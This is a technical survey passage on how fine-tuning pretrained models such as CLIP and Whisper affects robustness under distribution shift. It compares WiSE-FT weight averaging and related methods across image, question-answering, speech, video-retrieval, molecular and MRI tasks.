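The table compares the methods on CLIP ViT-B/16. The shifted score is the average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, which all the papers report. The fifth column gives each paper's ImageNet and shifted scores for ordinary fine-tuning. The ρ values use Andreassen and colleagues' baseline for ImageNetV2. The results for FLYP and for WiSE-FT with a tuned α come from Kim and colleagues' StarFT experiments, those for the soup from Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, and those for WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 from the R-Adapter comparison.

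| Method | ImageNet | Shifted | ρ on ImageNetV2 | Ordinary fine-tuning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 59.5% | +6.5 pp | | |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 81.7% | 64.4% | +1.9 pp | 80.7% / 53.7% | |
| WiSE-FT, α with the best ImageNet accuracy | 81.8% | 62.5% | +1.5 pp | 81.3% / 58.8% | |
| Soup of five models | 84.4% | 60.0% | +0.5 pp | 83.7% / 56.5% | |
| VRF | 82.3% | 63.0% | +0.4 pp | 81.3% / 54.5% | |
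| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.6% | +0.6 pp | 81.3% / 58.8% | |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.3% | 62.7% | +0.6 pp | 82.8% / 57.1% | |
| StarFT | 82.9% | 64.4% | +1.4 pp | 81.3% / 58.8% | |
| GMixout | 82.8% | 60.7% | +1.3 pp | 83.7% / 56.5% | The team chose the 10% share after trials on DomainNet that weighed robustness too |
| R-Adapter | 82.0% | 66.0% | +2.3 pp | 80.7% / 53.7% | Default settings are not the best for ImageNet but do better under shift |

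The warning about R-Adapter concerns small differences. On ViT-B/32, a switch-off probability of 0.1 scored 0.2 pp higher on ImageNet than the default of 0.2, but 0.3 pp lower under shift. A larger margin in the loss showed a similar pattern. Someone tuning on reference data alone would probably have chosen slightly different settings and lost perhaps 0.5 pp under shift.

The accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning under distribution shift varies by 5 pp between papers, so WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 is a better basis for comparing methods than each method's gain over its own baseline. Only R-Adapter clearly beats WiSE-FT under shift, by 1.6 pp. StarFT matches it under shift and is 1.2 pp more accurate on ImageNet. Lipsum-FT and GMixout are more accurate on ImageNet but less accurate under shift, possibly in part because their training recipes fit ImageNet more closely. Differences of 1 or 2 pp between papers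 are too small to rank the methods reliably.

No method keeps more than about a third of zero-shot CLIP's ρ on ImageNetV2, partly because higher accuracy leaves less room above the trend line. These methods mostly raise accuracy on both in-distribution and shifted data without keeping the model as far above the trend as the zero-shot one.

#### What remains after interpolation

The StarFT paper also averages each fine-tuned model with the zero-shot weights, choosing α by ImageNet accuracy. Its comparison also includes CAR-FT, which penalises changes in how the model recognises a picture's context, and CaRot, which adds a penalty to the matching loss when the model departs from a slowly updated copy of itself.

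| Training method | Shifted accuracy | After interpolation | ImageNet after interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.8% | 62.5% | 81.8% |
| FLYP | 60.6% | 62.6% | 82.9% |
| CAR-FT | 62.5% | 63.6% | 82.0% |
| CaRot | 63.4% | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| StarFT | 64.4% | 64.5% | 83.0% |

The gap between the best and worst methods shrinks from 5.6 to 2.0 pp. FLYP's advantage under shift almost disappears, though it keeps a 1.1 pp lead on ImageNet. The R-Adapter comparison gives the same result over five shifted tests, with 63.1% for FLYP after interpolation and 63.0% for WiSE-FT. Methods that keep the model close to the zero-shot model during training gain little from interpolating towards it afterwards, since both have much the same effect. Lipsum-FT may be an exception, since interpolation still improved its accuracy under shift in Nam and colleagues' plots.

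WiSE-FT, the simplest method, also does well on datasets other than ImageNet when the zero-shot model is good. In one team's experiments with models fine-tuned on DomainNet's sketches, WiSE-FT averaged 75.2% accuracy on three other styles, and GMixout averaged 75.3%.

The more elaborate methods are worth their added complexity where zero-shot CLIP is weak. On the wildlife photographs of WILDS-iWildCam, GMixout scored 38.4 in macro F1 on new cameras, compared with 36.4 for ordinary fine-tuning and 31.1 for WiSE-FT with α = 0.5. GMixout's reference point moves with training, so it does not keep pulling the weights back to a model that can hardly do the task. StarFT's rule of leaving out right-class pairs has a similar effect and raised its score on new cameras from 35.0 to 37.1. CaRot, which keeps learning from a copy that starts out as the zero-shot model, scored 29.2 on new cameras, well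 below the 35.6 of ordinary fine-tuning in the same comparison.

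## Language, speech, video and other tasks outside image classification

People also adapt general models to answer questions, transcribe speech, search video, predict molecular properties and reconstruct medical scans. The image results raise three questions in each of these fields: whether a general model loses less performance under distribution shift than one trained for the task, whether narrow fine-tuning removes that advantage, and whether averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones restores it.

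Averaging hurt a small CLIP on the wildlife photographs, a task it could hardly do before fine-tuning, so a reasonable guess is that the pattern carries over to other tasks when the general model is already good at them beforehand. Few studies outside image classification fit a baseline trend, so most of the evidence there concerns relative robustness (τ), which is how much fine-tuning changes a model's score on shifted data.

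### Question answering

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) ran the closest counterpart to the image experiments in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They tested more than 350 language models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on questions about a passage of text. Their reference test was SQuAD, which has 10,570 questions about Wikipedia articles. The 15 shifted tests used other sources, including news articles, Reddit posts, Amazon reviews, film plots, school textbooks and medical papers. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. People score about 95 on SQuAD.

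The baseline trend came from models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD's training set and was roughly straight on the logit scale, as it is for images. A model's architecture did not affect its distance from this trend, and its size had little effect. Training only a small share of the weights, with LoRA or similar methods, did not help, and neither did two methods meant to make fine-tuning more robust.

Models that answered without changes to their weights lay well above the trend. Zero-shot models received only the passage and the question, while in-context learning models also received a few solved examples in the prompt. The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but about the same on the shifted tests.

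Fine-tuning removed this advantage gradually. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-type models on 16 to 1,024 examples. With more examples, the models' SQuAD scores rose and their average effective robustness (ρ) fell, much as it did for CLIP's linear probes. Robustness also depended on how the models produced answers. One common method adds a new layer that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage. Models fine-tuned this way on a few examples stayed close to the ordinary trend, while models that kept their own output layer and learned to write out the answer stayed above it. The new layer starts with random weights, so this result fits Kumar and colleagues' account of how a poor starting layer distorts features, though Awadalla and colleagues did not test that explanation.

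The exceptions support the guess about the general model's skill. On SearchQA, which pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with search-engine results, most zero-shot and in-context models had no advantage. Only GPT-J and OPT-175B, two of the larger ones, did better. On a new set of Wikipedia questions, every model scored nearly as well as on SQuAD, so there was hardly any drop in score to avoid.

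The evidence covers one reference test and models from 2022 or earlier, which are far weaker than today's. Awadalla and colleagues did not average weights, so their experiments do not answer the third question.

### Language tasks where fine-tuning helps

Some later results seem to contradict this. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026), code-writing models lost an average of 78.2% of their score on altered versions of the test problems. After ordinary fine-tuning they lost 12.8%, and after fine-tuning that included altered examples they lost 8.2%.

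These are synthetic shifts, on which CLIP had no special advantage either. Measuring the relative drop also favours models with high scores. A model that goes from solving 10 of 100 problems to 2 after the alteration loses 80% of its score, while a model that goes from 50 to 40 loses only 20%, although it fails on 10 additional problems rather than 8.

In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), fine-tuning also made small language models less sensitive to the wording of prompts. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, with the prompt phrased in three ways. Models that relied on examples in the prompt were more accurate with some phrasings than others, and fine-tuning on one phrasing removed this gap. All the reviews came from the same collection, so the result concerns sensitivity to prompts, not a natural shift in the data.

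Detecting AI-written text is a better test of the guess, because general detectors are not very good at it. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that detectors fine-tuned on several pooled benchmarks did better on unseen benchmarks than reference detectors without fine-tuning, so the general model had no advantage to lose. The fine-tuned detectors still did far worse on unseen data than on familiar data, and they were overconfident. An ordinary fine-tuned detector gave a probability of at most 5% or at least 95% to 99.4% of 10,000 texts from ten unseen domains.

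*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) covers a more natural shift, between sets of real user prompts. It compares 81 fine-tuned models with models fine-tuned on the shifted prompts, over 192 pairs of datasets. This measures how much performance a fine-tuned model loses under a shift, but the comparison includes no prompted model, so it can't show whether prompting would lose less.

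### Speech recognition

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, learned from large amounts of varied audio, much as CLIP learned from web pictures. In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, Gündüz (2026) fine-tuned Whisper large-v3-turbo with LoRA on 997 hours of Turkish speech, more than half of it podcasts. The fine-tuned model came first on several public tests of a Turkish leaderboard. The table gives word error rates, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct transcript.

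| Test | Unmodified Whisper | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| MediaSpeech, similar to the training data | 12.17% | 9.02% |
| The leaderboard's private set of noisy recordings | 11.87% | 12.82% |
| FLEURS, sentences read aloud | 6.55% | 9.18% |
| FLEURS, average over 20 versions with noise and compression | 10.92% | 13.49% |

Another team, which had no part in choosing the models, built the FLEURS test from 100 recordings. All five fine-tuned models did worse than the unmodified model. Averaged over the 20 versions, the drop ranged from 1.3 percentage points for the model with the most varied training data to 4.4 for one trained mostly on synthetic news speech.

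Gündüz did not notice the problem before submitting because the in-house tests for choosing between models came from the same collections as the training data. On one of these tests, a fine-tuned model beat the best unmodified Whisper by 7.52% to 7.79%, but on FLEURS it was worse than even the smaller unmodified version. Reference accuracy hides differences in robustness in the same way when people fine-tune CLIP.

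#### Why averaging did not help

Gündüz then fine-tuned the larger Whisper-large-v3 on 875 hours of more varied speech and averaged its weights with the originals, using a mixing weight α from 0.3 to 0.7. On the main test for choosing a model, the error rate rose steadily as the original weights got a larger share, so plain fine-tuning beat every average.

This differs from the result for CLIP, but the test involved no real distribution shift. Its 4,181 clips came from the Turkish Speech Corpus, a collection of YouTube recordings that also supplied 184 hours of the training data. The clips were new to the model, but their speakers, topics and recording conditions were similar to those in training. This makes it a reference test, on which fine-tuning had cut the error rate from 20.28% to 17.06%. Averaging does not always help on image reference tests either, as the results for Google's ALIGN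 showed.

FLEURS was closer to a real shift, although Gündüz used a separate part of it to decide when to stop training. The varied training data had already removed most of the problem there:

| Model | Turkish Speech Corpus clips | FLEURS |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Whisper-large-v3 | 20.28% | 8.26% |
| Fine-tuned | 17.06% | 8.34% |
| Average of three saved versions from the fine-tuning run | 17.01% | 8.16% |

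The fine-tuned model was only 0.08 points worse than the unmodified one on FLEURS, so averaging had almost no lost accuracy to restore. Averaging with α = 0.7 gave an error rate of 8.32%. The earlier models had lost much more, but the study reports no FLEURS score for any of them averaged with the unmodified Whisper. The only average in that comparison combined two fine-tuned models and scored 13.13%, between their individual scores of 13.11% and 13.49%. It is therefore still unknown whether averaging restores robustness in speech recognition.

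#### Kazakh, where Whisper starts out weak

Whisper is much worse at Kazakh than at Turkish, which makes Kazakh a useful check on the guess about the general model's skill. Gündüz fine-tuned Whisper-large-v3 on 12.5 hours of people reading Kazakh aloud. The error rate fell from 33.2% to 31.9% on similar recordings. On a separate collection of 9,350 recordings it rose from 57.4% to 58.6%, with these changes by type:

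| Type of recording | Unmodified Whisper | Change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 85.4% | −5.7 points |
| Radio | 66.4% | +1.6 points |
| Podcasts | 64.1% | +4.0 points |
| Talk shows | 62.0% | +2.9 points |
| Television news | 52.4% | +1.3 points |
| Volunteers' recordings | 46.1% | +1.1 points |

Only the changes for podcasts, television news and volunteers' recordings remain clearly different from zero after correction for six comparisons. The guess still does not fit well, because a model that gets most words wrong should have little room to get worse, yet it got worse on podcasts. The similarity between the training data and the test recordings seems to matter more. Prepared speeches in parliament resemble reading aloud, while podcasts are mostly spontaneous conversation.

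The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the model. Gündüz trained Whisper and MMS, Meta's multilingual speech model, on the same 12.5 hours of volunteers' recordings and tested both on the other five types of recording. Whisper's error rate rose by 2.23 points, and MMS's fell by 3.46. The changes were nearly the same across three training runs of each model. The models may differ because Whisper writes its transcript one piece at a time, each depending on the text so far, so it can adapt to the kind of language in its training data. MMS has no component that does this. However, the two models also differ in their pretraining and in several other ways.

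### Video retrieval

In video retrieval, a model ranks a collection of clips by how well they match a text query. General models are good at queries about what is visible and worse at queries about the direction of an action, such as whether a cup is pushed or pulled. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* tests ways to teach models direction without losing their general retrieval ability. The scores below are the percentage of queries for which the right clip ranked first. "General" is the average over six benchmarks, five of which were not in the training data. "Direction" is a test whose collection also contains a reversed copy of every clip.

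| Model | General | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, unmodified | 58.4 | 55.5 |
| Trained on action clips with LoRA | 54.7 | 57.8 |
| The same, averaged with the original at α = 0.5 | 58.9 | 61.0 |
| Trained on action clips, all language-model weights | 50.1 | 59.7 |
| The same, averaged with the original at α = 0.5 | 56.7 | 63.4 |
| LoRA with a penalty for moving away from the original outputs | 58.4 | 58.6 |
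| The same, with an extra loss that separates clips from their reversed copies | 58.4 | 63.2 |

Fine-tuning lowered general retrieval, and averaging recovered all of the loss with LoRA and most of it with full training. The averaged models also beat both the original and the fine-tuned models on direction, as averaged CLIP models often do on images. This is the clearest success for averaging outside image classification, and it fits the guess, because the original model was already good at general retrieval. It also shows that averaging can work with LoRA, although it failed with LoRA on the wildlife photographs.

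The penalty alone preserved general retrieval about as well as averaging, but the model learned less about direction. The complete method scored higher because of the extra loss, and averaging can match that score if training includes the same loss.

Across 28 variants, general retrieval had a correlation of 0.92 with how similar the model's outputs for each clip stayed to the original ones. The distance that the weights moved predicted general retrieval less well. A penalty on that distance kept the LoRA weights several times closer to their starting point but only raised general retrieval from 54.7 to 56.6. Nam and colleagues had found the same with CLIP, where keeping the predictions stable worked better than keeping the weights close.

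The general and action benchmarks have different kinds of queries, so these are not shifts in the strict sense that ρ requires. In this experiment, averaging restored an ability the model had begun to lose, as it did in the bird-species experiment. The researchers chose α and the penalty strength on the test data, though other settings gave similar results.

### Molecules

Networks pretrained on millions of molecules can learn to predict properties such as toxicity or solubility from a few labelled examples. Before that, they have no trained output layer for these properties, and so no zero-shot classifier. If the guess is right, averaging should help little here.

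In *RoFt-Mol*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2025) compared eight fine-tuning methods on six pretrained models. They created shifts by testing on molecules whose core structures (scaffolds) or sizes differed from those in training. For WiSE-FT, they averaged the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned encoders and kept the fine-tuned output layer. The table gives results for Mole-BERT, which was pretrained without labels. The AUC columns show the average over eight yes-or-no tasks, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The solubility columns show the typical error size, so lower is better.

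| Method | AUC, new scaffolds | AUC, new sizes | Solubility error, new scaffolds | Solubility error, new sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 73.8 | 71.8 | 1.13 | 1.42 |
| Linear probe | 71.5 | 69.0 | 1.61 | 2.07 |
| WiSE-FT | 73.6 | 72.3 | 1.26 | 1.81 |
| Penalty on distance from the pretrained weights | 73.1 | 71.2 | 1.10 | 1.44 |

Averaging hardly changed the results on yes-or-no tasks. On tasks with numerical predictions, it made solubility predictions clearly worse but helped on a malaria dataset. With only 50 or 100 training examples, it was among the best methods for yes-or-no tasks. The linear probe was the worst method almost throughout, whereas with CLIP it usually did better than full fine-tuning under shift. The pretrained features of molecules are apparently not informative enough for these tasks, so the linear probe does badly because it leaves them unchanged.

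Liu and colleagues point out that the penalty on distance is itself a form of averaging. The reason is easiest to see for a single weight. Suppose fine-tuning alone would move it from θ₀ to θ₁, and the loss around θ₁ has curvature h. With a penalty of strength δ, training minimises

(h/2)(θ − θ₁)² + (δ/2)(θ − θ₀)²

and ends at

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, where α = h/(h + δ)

This is the WiSE-FT formula with a separate α for each direction in which the weights can move. If δ = 1, a direction with curvature 9 gets an α of 0.9, and one with curvature 0.25 gets an α of 0.2, so the model moves furthest in the directions where the training data matter most. WiSE-FT uses the same α in every direction, which may be why it does worse on numerical predictions that need precise adjustments.

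The team's method, DWiSE-FT, combines the two ideas and still works on finished models. With 50 training examples and molecules of new sizes, its solubility error was 1.49, compared with 2.62 for WiSE-FT and 2.39 for the penalty. The methods' results were much closer on most other tests.

For networks pretrained on labelled molecules, methods that kept the features close to the pretrained ones, or trained only some layers, generally did better than averaging.

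### MRI scans

MRI scanners can work faster if they take fewer measurements and a neural network reconstructs the image from them. In *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, Lin and Heckel (2024) trained networks to do this with a quarter of the measurements. They compared networks trained on fastMRI, the most widely used dataset, with networks trained on 13 datasets from different scanners and body parts.

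The varied training data lowered the error on new datasets without raising it on familiar ones. The error measures how different the reconstruction looks from the full scan. On one set of brain scans from another manufacturer's scanner, the best network had an error of 0.251 after training on fastMRI's brain scans and 0.173 after training on all 13 datasets. A network trained on the new scans themselves had an error of 0.161, so varied data closed most of the gap. On fastMRI's own brain scans, the first two networks both had an error of 0.206.

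Lin and Heckel also measured effective robustness by fitting a line to networks trained on a single source. Networks trained on several sources lay above this line, even when it was fitted to networks trained on the best single source. Mixing sources therefore worked better here than in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with CLIP, where the robustness of models trained on a mixture fell between that of models trained on each source alone.

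Lin and Heckel then fine-tuned the general networks on each of four new datasets in turn. Each time, the network improved on that dataset and got worse on all the others. Long training on one kind of scan had a similar effect even without pretraining. A network trained on one type of brain scan kept improving slightly on such scans for 60 passes through the data, but its results on knee scans got worse after the 15th. Lin and Heckel recommend stopping early, since the last improvements on familiar data are small. They did not try averaging the weights.

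### How well the guess fits

| Task | The general model before fine-tuning | Effect of narrow fine-tuning on other data | Averaging with the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Good if the model is large | Lowers ρ | Not tested |
| Turkish speech | Good | Raises the error rate by 1 to 4 points | Tested only where little was lost |
| Kazakh speech | Weak | Worse for Whisper, better for MMS | Not tested |
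| Video retrieval | Good | Lowers general retrieval by 4 to 8 points | Restores most or all of the loss |
| Molecules | Cannot do the task | No earlier ability to compare with | Little effect or worse, except with few examples |
| MRI reconstruction | Good | Worse on all other datasets | Not tested |

How well the general model does a task is a good guide to whether it has an advantage to lose. In each case where it did well, narrow fine-tuning made it less robust or worse on other data. A model that was weak at Kazakh also got worse, so initial skill alone does not decide the outcome. For fine-tuning to do this damage, the training data must also be narrow compared with the data the model is later used on. Fine-tuning on Gündüz's more varied Turkish mixture largely avoided the damage, although the new base model may also have helped.

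The original model's skill at the task should matter more for averaging, because that model supplies part of the final weights. The results for video retrieval and molecules agree with this, but they are only two cases and differ in many other respects. MRI reconstruction would be a good further test, because the general networks already do the task and fine-tuning is known to harm them on other scanners. They also need no new output layer, so anyone with both sets of weights could average them without further training.
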